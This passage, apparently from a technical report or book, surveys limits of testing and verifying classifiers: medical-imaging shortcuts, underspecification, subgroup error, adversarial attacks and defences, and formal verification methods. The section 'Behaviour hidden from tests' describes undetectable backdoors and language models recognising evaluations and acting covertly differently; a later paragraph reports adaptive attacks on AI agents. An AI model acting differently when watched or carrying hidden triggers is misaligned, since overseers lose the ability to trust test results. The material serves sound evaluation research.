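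Medical records contain many such traces of what doctors already think. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites classifiers that recognised collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, and doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Wong and colleagues think this may have contributed to the model's poor results.

A classifier can also use the hospital as a shortcut. Pathologists diagnose cancer from stained slices of tissue, and each hospital's staining and scanning give its images a recognisable look. If one hospital contributes most of the examples of a certain cancer, a classifier can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that somebody else trained on a broad collection of images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are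 unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of these for pathology. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a simple prediction from the internal representations of nine of the ten identified the hospital with 93 to 99% accuracy. The hospital was easier to identify than the type of cancer. Cancer classifiers built on these models tended to err by confusing a slide with slides of other classes from the same hospital.

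The presence of the information does not prove that a finished classifier uses it. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested whether classifiers do so by increasing the correlation between hospital and label. As the correlation rose, performance fell for most combinations of foundation model and classifier, although two foundation models held up well on a collection of breast cancer slides.

Testing on slides or X-rays from other hospitals often exposes such a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied systems that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays but failed at new hospitals. They caution that testing on outside data is not enough, because a shortcut may work at the new hospital too. For example, if both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients lying down, a classifier that detects the patient's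 position will pass at both.

Researchers can also hide the part of the image that matters and check whether the classifier still gets the answer right. *Mask of Truth* reports strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays from this method. For glaucoma, an eye disease, it found no sign of a shortcut in the performance figures, but it warns that such an analysis can miss shortcuts. A test reliably exposes a shortcut only if it includes cases where the shortcut gives the wrong label, and whoever collects those cases has to guess what the shortcut is.

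### Equal scores, different classifiers

In the surgical ink example, the data push every classifier towards the same mistake. D'Amour and colleagues' main finding is that training can also go wrong when the data do not determine what the classifier should learn. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that score equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere.

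Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same data, code and settings. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices, such as the network's initial parameters. The researchers then ran all 50 on ordinary test images, artificially damaged versions of those images, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

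| Images | Average accuracy of the 50 networks | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet test images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Same images, heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Same images, altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Same images, altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Distribution shift affects all 50 networks and explains the low averages. Underspecification adds the spread between networks. On pixelated images, this spread is more than 20 times as large as on the ordinary test, so a network two standard deviations above the average scores almost ten points higher than one two standard deviations below it. The ordinary scores did not usefully predict which networks would do better on damaged images, because the correlation between the two sets of scores was too weak to distinguish from zero.

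The spread on ObjectNet is small, yet any two of the networks disagreed on about 51% of its images, compared with about 25% of ordinary images from the same classes. The problem persisted with more training data. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 copies of a larger network that had first learned from a collection of 300 million images. These scored 86.2% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the standard deviation was 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

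The effect also appeared in a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. Ten copies differed more on images from a type of camera that wasn't in the training data than on the standard test set. The smaller number of images from that camera type could not easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). The evidence from a skin classifier was weaker. Its accuracy on one skin type seemed to vary systematically between copies, but D'Amour and colleagues treat that analysis as exploratory.

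A test set with images from the new camera would have helped developers pick the best of the ten copies. They would have to repeat the test after every retraining, because a new seed can produce a classifier with different weaknesses. Developers can also constrain training so that it returns only classifiers with the required behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this need not lower the test score, but Kumar's earthquake classifier lost 13 points of accuracy when he forced its predictions to be consistent with the effect of stronger shaking.

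Differences between seeds also make it harder to tell which of two methods is better. Researchers had estimated that in 86% of medical imaging classification papers, the claim to outperform a rival method had more than a 5% chance of being false. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) added the variation between seeds to their calculation and found that such claims need even stronger evidence.

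### Rare groups in an average

Suppose the inputs fall into groups, where group g makes up a share w_g of all cases and the classifier errs on a share e_g of it. The overall error rate is the weighted sum

e = Σ w_g · e_g.

If the classifier errs on 40% of a group that makes up 2% of cases, and on 1% of everything else, the overall error rate is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.78%. Its accuracy is 98.2%, which doesn't reveal the high error rate in that group. If a hospital where the group makes up 30% of patients uses the same classifier, the overall error rate rises to 12.7%, although the error rates within the group and outside it are unchanged.

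*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this in Switzerland. The researchers ran a commercial AI system on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine, with 130 known cancers among them, and chose the single threshold that best balanced missed cancers against false alarms. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

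| Machine | Cancers | Cancers flagged by the AI | Accuracy on all mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 67 (90.5%) | 77% |
| GE | 21 | 19 (90.5%) | 78% |
| Philips | 35 | 23 (65.7%) | 95% |
| All | 130 | 109 (83.8%) | 82% |

The overall figure of 83.8% does not show that the system missed a third of the cancers on Philips images. Accuracy is even more misleading. By that measure, the Philips machine looks the best of the three, because very few women have cancer and the system seldom flagged its images. Setting a separate threshold for each machine raised the share of cancers flagged on Philips images to 77.1%, still well below the shares for the other two machines.

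Kelly and colleagues' results on stored mammograms showed a similar warning sign. The system's recall rate was 10.9% on the 4,692 mammograms from a newer model of X-ray machine, compared with 6.3% on those from the same manufacturer's older model. But the newer machine's mammograms made up only 4% of the test, so they hardly affected the overall rate of 6.5%. When the system later ran in London, its recall rates were close to 10.9%.

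A larger test set catches this problem if someone records the groups, but the main obstacle is the number of examples needed. By the rule of three, testers need about 300 examples without an error to show that the error rate within a group is below 1%. If the group makes up 2% of cases, a random sample must contain about 15,000 examples to include that many. With 35 cancers on Philips images, the 95% interval for the share flagged ran from 48% to 81%. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring the detection rate to within five percentage points takes 10,000 to 15,000 examinations for *each* group, and combining machine, age and ethnicity multiplies the number of groups.

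### Behaviour hidden from tests

The failures described so far are accidental, but a dishonest developer can also build them in deliberately. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that testing may then be unable to detect them. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The bank measures the classifier's accuracy on its own data and finds nothing wrong. But the company has kept a secret key, with which it can change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the classifier approves it. This hidden mechanism is called a backdoor, and the company could sell its use to applicants.

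One theorem shows that a developer can give any classifier a backdoor that testers cannot detect if they can run the classifier on any input but cannot look inside it. Without the backdoor's key, no efficient algorithm limited to such tests will find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.) The two classifiers therefore have practically the same accuracy. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does much of the internet's security.

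Goldwasser and colleagues proved another theorem, in which the examiner also sees every parameter of the network and all the training data. It covers only two simple training methods, which combine randomly chosen features of the input. The dishonest developer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers and computer scientists believe, no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting network from a clean one. The proof for one method relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the proof for the other relies on the problem of finding a fully connected cluster hidden in a random network of points. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to deep networks trained in the usual way.

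This result also limits verification. A sound verifier could never prove local robustness for the backdoored networks, because every input has a close neighbour with a different class. If it could efficiently prove local robustness for clean networks of these kinds, its answers would tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. A sound verifier for such networks must therefore either be slow or fail to certify even the harmless ones.

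The bank has some defences. It can supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. This helps if the company provides only computing power, but much less if it also provides the expertise. The bank can also add random noise to every input before classifying it, but this works only if it knows how large the secret alterations can be. A few extra rounds of training may not help, because a developer can make the backdoors of the first theorem survive them.

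Language models can undermine a test without any secret key, because they sometimes recognise it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, on which the best of nine leading models told tests from real use with an AUC of 0.83, or 0.95 when the transcripts showed a model acting as an agent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activations of all six models it studied separated the two kinds of prompt to some degree. Models may not mention that they have recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on this. When asked afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it brought the subject up unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Recognising a test can also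 affect behaviour. The same paper cites an experiment in which researchers inserted or removed a model's reasoning about being tested, and this changed how often it acted covertly. For a model like that, a test score describes its behaviour during tests, and more tests of the same kind cannot show how it behaves in use.

### Which failures more data can fix

More test data from the same source are enough only for detecting failures on rare groups, and only if the records show who belongs to which group. Detecting failures from distribution shift requires labelled data from the place and time of use, and fresh data whenever the machines or the patients change. Shortcuts and underspecification are harder to detect because the test data must include cases on which a good classifier and a bad one give different answers, such as cancers without ink or images from a camera that the training data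 lacked. To collect such cases, testers must either suspect the weakness beforehand or search for inputs that reveal it.

Hidden behaviour is the one problem of the five that test data cannot fix. More realistic tests help with language models only while the models cannot distinguish them from real use. Even a test set drawn perfectly from real use does not help against a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe, because the inputs that trigger it almost never occur until someone with the key creates them.

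## Can a search for failures replace a proof?

A random sample will almost certainly miss a very rare failure, but a tester who can examine the classifier may still find it by searching, often within seconds. Such a search is the strongest form of testing, but even if it finds no failure, one may still exist.

### How an attack searches

Most attacks on image classifiers treat the search as an optimisation problem. The attacker starts from an image x that the classifier gets right and picks a loss L, a number that grows as the scores shift from the correct class c towards a wrong one. With N(z) again standing for the network's scores on an image z, the attacker tries to

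maximise L(N(z), c) over all images z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

If the highest score at z belongs to a class other than c, then z is an adversarial example.

The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker raises the loss. Training uses gradients to adjust the parameters, whereas an attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the pixels:

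z ← P(z + η · sign(∇L)).

Every pixel moves by a small step η in the direction that raises the loss. The projection P then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. The attack repeats this for tens, hundreds or thousands of steps, sometimes from several random starting points. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so PGD is practical even for very large networks.

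PGD climbs towards higher loss from wherever it starts, and it can get stuck on a minor peak while an adversarial example lies elsewhere in the region. It can also fail for more trivial reasons, such as the scale of the network's scores. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) points out that multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant changes none of its predictions, so its robustness stays the same. But the most common loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. With inflated scores, p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. One published CIFAR-10 classifier had this problem without deliberate inflation, and PGD found few adversarial examples for it until Croce and Hein divided its scores by a constant.

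### Bounds from above and below

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that a classifier gets right under *every* allowed perturbation. An attack that succeeds on an image proves that the image does not count towards this share. A verifier that succeeds proves that it does. Images on which both fail remain undecided, so

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard for accuracy under attack. Its documentation includes a demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images, in which an attack may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the full brightness range. The classifier gets 46 of the unaltered images right. Under a simple PGD attack, it still gets 29 right, or 58% of the 50. A better version of PGD reduces this to 27, and a second version reduces it to 26. Robust accuracy on these images is therefore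 at most 52%, so the 58% estimate was too high. A still better attack might lower the figure again, and only proofs can establish a lower bound.

Sometimes the two bounds meet. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the same leaderboard, trained without any defence, scores 94.78% on unaltered test images and 0.00% under attack. No share can be below zero, so the attack alone settles its robust accuracy. For the best defended network, attacks reduce accuracy from 93.68% to 73.71%. The leaderboard gives no certified figure for that network, so its entry alone is compatible with any robust accuracy from zero to 73.71%. If a verifier proved 40% of the test images robust, the range would shrink to between 40% and 73.71%, and the remaining uncertainty would come from the third of the images on which neither method had succeeded. (All these figures describe the test images. A claim about new images also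 needs the statistical margin that any test score needs.)

### Defences that passed their designers' tests

For years, researchers mistook the upper bound for the true value. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against attackers who know the whole network. Seven of the defences worked mainly by making the gradient useless, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and the other partly.

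One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code changes in jumps, so the gradient is zero between them. The designers had built an attack for such codes and reported 80% accuracy against it on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues ran the network unchanged but computed the gradient as if the jumps were smooth ramps, and their attack reduced accuracy to 30%.

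Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a more thorough attack as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged the gradient over many random resizings reduced the accuracy to zero.

The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, in which the training algorithm attacks the network as it learns and teaches it the correct class for whatever the attack finds. In its standard form, it looks for parameters θ that solve

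min over θ of the average over training examples of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(N_θ(x + δ), c) ],

with PGD approximating the inner maximum. A network trained this way kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 30% for thermometer encoding came from a network that combined the encoding with adversarial training, so the encoding had made matters worse. The designers had trained that network against their own weak attack, and it had learned to resist only that.

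Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack is failing for technical reasons. One is that accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change every pixel by any amount, and so could replace the image altogether. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read marks on ballots, one attack with no effective limit still left a network 16% accurate because the attack was faulty. After the list appeared, developers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that it doesn't capture every case.

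By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack, meaning one built for that defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, picked thirteen such defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. One of the defences keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which values survive, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient at any single point is misleading. The designers claimed 50.0% accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image to find the overall slope, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

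Another defence adds noise to an image and uses the change in the classifier's scores to detect adversarial examples. Its designers claimed that it caught 71.4% of them. Tramèr and colleagues altered images until their scores, both with and without noise, matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

These attacks used only well-known techniques. The designers had the same tools, and most made a real effort, but they stopped when their own attacks failed. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis showed to be ineffective. The effort put into the search also matters with language models. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain,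 Hartmann and Li (2026) found that attacks on AI agents succeeded 0 to 1% of the time in a single round and 7.9 to 16.8% of the time when the attacker had 15 rounds to adapt.

### Standard attacks and leaderboards

One remedy is to use attacks that the defence's designers did not choose. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a suite called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third also uses gradients, while the fourth uses only the network's outputs, so it still works when the gradient is useless. They ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

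Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles a separate attack for each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. This somewhat weakens Tramèr and colleagues' claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Results from AI agents weaken it further. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, agents received the paper and code for a defence and had to write an attack on it. Together they broke 37% of the defences as originally published and 87% of simplified versions written for teaching. The best-known model in that experiment was Claude Opus 4, from 2025, so the figures are probably out of date.

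RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard attack and restricts which defences developers may enter. According to Croce and colleagues, a defence normally has to have usable gradients, behave the same way each time, and contain no optimisation loop, because defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. Croce and colleagues also accept results from stronger attacks and aim to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each defence.

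That policy affects the ranking. The MeanSparse network scored 78.21% under a 50-step PGD attack in the 2024 paper that introduced it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% under AutoAttack and calls it the most robust CIFAR-10 model. RobustBench's own table lists it at 73.10%, probably because of a stronger attack, and ranks it second, behind the network with 73.71%.

The leading figure has risen far above the 47% of 2018, but both leaders date from 2024, and none of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's July 2026 study is newer. Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, where the 98 networks scored on average 7.6 points below undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

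### Methods from software testing

Gradient attacks search for only one kind of failure, a change of class under small perturbations. Software engineers have broader methods for finding faults, and several research groups have adapted them to neural networks. In *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) survey these efforts and describe two obstacles: testers usually have no independent source of correct answers for new inputs, and there are far too many inputs to try.

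Metamorphic testing does not need correct answers, because it checks a relation between two outputs. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output and checks that the effect occurs. If a classifier recognizes a stop sign in a photograph but reports a speed limit sign when the photograph is slightly blurred, at least one of the two answers is wrong, and nobody had to label the blurred picture to find this out. Kumar's rule that stronger shaking must not lower the predicted risk is a relation of this kind, although a metamorphic tester would check it only on as many pairs of sites as time allowed. Thinking of the relations and writing them down is laborious. The altered inputs can also be unrealistic, a complaint that Marijan and Gotlieb report about the synthetic road scenes from a tool called DeepTest.

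Coverage is meant to measure how thorough a set of tests is. For ordinary programs, engineers measure the share of statements that the tests execute. This is of little use for a neural network, since almost any input runs the same code. DeepXplore, a tool from 2017, instead measures *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. To find errors without labels, it runs several networks built for the same task and looks for disagreements, so it misses any error that all of them share.

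Full neuron coverage is very easy to reach. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) use a toy network with two input numbers and six hidden neurons. The input (0, 1) activates four of the neurons, and (0, −1) activates the other two. These two tests give 100% coverage, even though the network accepts every point in a plane. A few training examples can be enough to reach full coverage of a realistic network. The measure ignores combinations of neurons. Six neurons have up to 64 patterns of on and off, and a classifier may go wrong in only one of them.

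Sun and colleagues propose stricter criteria, modelled on a rule for testing avionics software. One criterion applies to each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers. It requires two tests between which both neurons switch on or off, but no other neuron in the earlier layer does. Tests generated to meet such criteria exposed adversarial examples.

That is weak evidence that higher coverage finds more *real* faults. Sun and colleagues used adversarial examples as a stand-in for bugs, and a gradient attack can search for those without measuring coverage. Marijan and Gotlieb report that a network can have trivial adversarial examples even after a set of tests achieves full neuron coverage. A high coverage score may show that the tests were varied, but it does not bound the number of failures they missed.

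Fuzzing produces many randomly altered inputs and checks each for failure. Goodfellow and Papernot cited its success in computer security as a model for partial verification, and Goodfellow later co-wrote TensorFuzz, which applies fuzzing to neural networks. TensorFuzz uses coverage to guide its random changes and did better than purely random testing. DeepHunter combines fuzzing with metamorphic testing by making only changes that should preserve an image's meaning.

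### What a successful search is worth

A search for failures is most useful when it finds one, because an adversarial example proves that the classifier is not robust at that point. Anyone can check the example by running the classifier once, regardless of how the tester found it or whether the search method has any theory behind it.

Searching also requires little access to the classifier. PGD needs gradients, but other attacks need only the scores, or even just the predicted class. A tester can therefore attack a commercial product without knowing its parameters, or attack the complete system in use, including any software that prepares the images.

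Developers can use the failures to repair the classifier, as adversarial training does on a large scale. The repair may not reach beyond the kind of change that the search tried. Croce and colleagues ran four CIFAR-10 networks on images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended network got 74.4% right, while three that had been hardened against small pixel changes got between 22.0% and 38.8%. (Averaged over many kinds of image damage, adversarial training does help.)

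A developer who wants a guarantee for a stated set of inputs still needs a proof, but it makes sense to search for a counterexample first, as many verifiers do.

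## How does a program prove something about every input in a region?

A search tries inputs one at a time, so it can miss a failure even in a small region. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten 8. Projected gradient descent (PGD) ran for 200 steps with 10 random restarts and found no permitted alteration that changed the network's prediction. An exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a 2.

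A verifier handles the whole region at once by using the trained parameters to calculate limits that the network's values cannot exceed for any input in the region. A network small enough to check by hand can show how the main methods do this and where each one falls short.

### A network with two hidden units

The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Each can take any value from −1 to 1, so the region is a square. The hidden layer consists of two ReLUs, units that compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is "on" when z is positive and "off" when z is negative. The two ReLUs receive

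z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

There are two classes, and the same one is correct everywhere in the square. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other:

margin = c − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂),

where c is a constant. The network is right wherever the margin is positive. (With ten classes there would be nine margins to check, one for each wrong class.)

We will use two versions of this network that differ only in c. With c = 2.5, the margin is positive on the whole square, and we will try to prove this using the methods below. With c = 1.99, the network fails, for instance at (1, 0), where both ReLUs output 1 and the margin is −0.01.

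Random testing can hardly distinguish the two versions. When both ReLUs are on, their outputs add up to 2x₁, so the second version fails in a strip along the right edge where x₁ is at least 0.995. The strip is 0.005 wide and about 2 high, so its area is about 0.01, or 0.25% of the square's area of 4. Two triangles at the corners also fail, but they are too small to affect this figure. The chance that 100 uniformly random tests all miss the strip is 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. A tester would need about 1,200 random tests to have a 95% chance of hitting it.

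PGD finds the strip easily from most starting points, because the gradient leads to the right edge. But if it starts in the quarter of the square nearest the left edge, where both ReLUs are off, the gradient is zero, so PGD never moves.

### Interval bounds

The simplest way to cover all inputs is to calculate with ranges instead of numbers. For c = 2.5:

1. Since x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, z₁ and z₂ both lie between −2 and 2.
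2. The output of each ReLU therefore lies between 0 and 2.
3. The margin is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5.

The lower bound is negative, so the answer is "inconclusive". The bound is too low because the third step allows both ReLUs to output 2 at once, since the separate intervals omit the fact that z₁ and z₂ depend on the same inputs. Both outputs could be 2 only if x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ − x₂ = 2, which requires x₁ = 2, a value outside the square.

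Researchers call this method interval bound propagation. For local robustness, the calculation starts with the range from x₀ − ε to x₀ + ε for each pixel. Suppose a layer computes z = Wy + b, where the values y lie between known limits l and u. Write W⁺ for the matrix W with its negative entries set to zero and W⁻ for W with its positive entries set to zero. Then

W⁺l + W⁻u + b ≤ z ≤ W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

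A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so the verifier only has to apply it to both ends of the range. According to Gowal and colleagues, the whole process takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

Interval bound propagation is sound because the true values always lie within its limits, but it is incomplete because it can fail to prove a true property, as it just did. The error can grow with every layer of a deep network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, used interval bounds in parts of some digit classifiers to save memory. The resulting lower bounds on the outputs differed from those of a tighter method by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

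The looseness also depends on the network. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues included the interval bounds in the training objective, so that training favoured networks with tight bounds. Their networks reached a certified accuracy of 97.8% on handwritten digits for changes of up to 0.1 of the brightness range, and 32% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255. They used interval bounds for training and a slower, exact method for the final check.

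### Linear bounds

A verifier can keep track of how z₁ and z₂ depend on the inputs by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. Suppose it already knows that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of the ReLU is flat from l to 0 and then rises to the point (u, u). It never goes above the line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

It also never goes below the line 0 or the line z. The three lines form a triangle around the graph, so researchers call this the triangle relaxation.

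In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. The calculation is then:

1. ReLU(z₁) ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and ReLU(z₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1.
2. Adding the two gives ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ x₁ + 2, because x₂ cancels.
3. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − (x₁ + 2) = 0.5 − x₁.
4. The lowest value of 0.5 − x₁ on the square is −0.5, at x₁ = 1.

This improves the bound from −1.5 to −0.5, but the answer is still "inconclusive". At the point (1, 0), the upper line allows each ReLU an output of 1.5 when the true output is 1.

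CROWN, a widely used family of methods, extends this to deep networks. It starts from the margin and works backwards. At each layer it replaces every ReLU with one of its lines, choosing the upper line if the ReLU's output pushes the margin down and a lower line if it pushes the margin up. When it reaches the inputs, it has a linear function A·x + b that is never greater than the margin. The minimum of this function over all x within ε of x₀ in every coordinate is simply

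A·x₀ + b − ε Σ|Aᵢ|.

Before replacing a ReLU, CROWN needs lower and upper limits, l and u, on the ReLU's input. These come from interval bounds or from a separate backward pass for that unit. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is either on or off throughout the region, so it is already linear there and the replacement is exact. Smaller regions have more such units and are usually easier to verify.

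For the lower line, any slope between 0 and 1 is valid. A slope of 0 fits more closely for inputs that turn the ReLU off, and a slope of 1 for inputs that turn it on. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that the variant α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent until the bound stops rising. Adjusting the slopes cannot help in the example, because both ReLUs lower the margin and only their upper lines affect the bound.

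CROWN and α-CROWN are sound but not complete. In the example, no choice of lines within the two triangles can raise the bound above −0.5.

### Splitting into cases

The triangle is needed only because the verifier does not know whether a ReLU is on or off. It can settle this by considering the two cases separately. For c = 2.5:

1. *Suppose z₁ ≤ 0.* The first ReLU outputs 0 and the second at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. Interval bounds are enough to prove this case.
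2. *Suppose z₁ ≥ 0.* The first ReLU outputs exactly x₁ + x₂. With the upper line for the second, the margin is at least 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1 = 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. At (1, 1) this is −0.5, so the case is still undecided and the verifier splits it on the sign of z₂.

This leaves three cases:

| Case | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
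| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |

Every point of the square belongs to at least one of these cases, so the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere, which proves the property. No larger bound holds, because the margin at (1, 0) is exactly 0.5.

This method is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of undecided cases, quickly calculates a bound for each, removes the cases whose bound is positive and splits the rest. Two ReLUs have four combinations of on and off, but the verifier needed only three cases because it settled the first without a second split. In a large network, an early bound can remove an enormous number of combinations at once.

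Branch and bound also finds counterexamples. The linear bound 0.5 − x₁ is lowest at x₁ = 1, so the verifier can run the real network at a point there, such as (1, 0). With c = 2.5, the margin at that point is 0.5, so the apparent failure came from the approximation and the verifier has to split. With c = 1.99, the margin is −0.01, which refutes the property without splitting. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes the same cycle in ordinary software verification, where a tool checks each suspected failure against the real system and refines its model if the failure is false.

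For ReLU networks, branch and bound is complete as well as sound. After it has split on every ReLU, the margin in each case is a linear function on a region with flat sides, and the verifier can calculate its minimum exactly. A case may also need its own conditions to reach a good bound. If a case assumes z ≥ 0, then for any number β ≥ 0,

minimum of f(x) where z(x) ≥ 0 is at least the minimum of f(x) − βz(x) over the whole region,

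because subtracting βz can only lower the value where z ≥ 0. β-CROWN adds such terms to the backward pass and adjusts the β values by gradient ascent. It therefore avoids solving a separate optimisation problem for each case, and a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at the same time. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, is built on this method.

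A verifier can split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. In the example, if it cuts the square into 25 equal squares with sides of 0.4, plain interval arithmetic can prove a margin of at least 0.1 in each. This divides each input's range into five intervals, which is practical for two inputs and still possible for five. For an image of 784 pixels, the same grid would have 5⁷⁸⁴ cells. Verifiers therefore tend to split the inputs of small control systems and the ReLUs of image classifiers.

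### Handing the problem to a general solver

The first exact verifiers used solvers built for other purposes. The user describes the network as a list of constraints, adds the statement that the property fails, and asks the solver for values that satisfy everything. If no such values exist, the property holds. In the example, the solver searches for a point in the square where ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≥ c.

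The equations for z₁ and z₂ are linear and present no difficulty. Each ReLU, with output y, becomes a choice between two sets of linear constraints:

(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z ≤ 0 and y = 0).

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver handles such a mixture of logic and arithmetic in two parts. As Leofante and colleagues explain, the first part treats every constraint as a true-or-false statement and picks a combination that satisfies the logic. The second checks whether the chosen constraints can all hold as arithmetic. If they can't, it identifies the conflict, and the first part then avoids every combination that contains it. This method is sound and complete, but *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, notes that the solver may have to consider every combination of on and off, which takes an amount of work exponential in the number of ReLUs.

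Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, reduced this problem by postponing the choices. Their method extends the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure for linear constraints that starts from values that may break some limits and repairs them one after another. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets them disagree for a while. A possible run on the example with c = 1.99 begins with every variable at zero:

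1. The two outputs must add up to at least 1.99, so the solver raises the first output to 1.99.
2. The first ReLU's input is still 0, which does not match. The solver raises it to 1.99 too.
3. That input is x₁ + x₂, so the solver sets x₁ to its limit of 1 and x₂ to 0.99.
4. The second ReLU's input is now x₁ − x₂ = 0.01, so the solver sets its output to 0.01.

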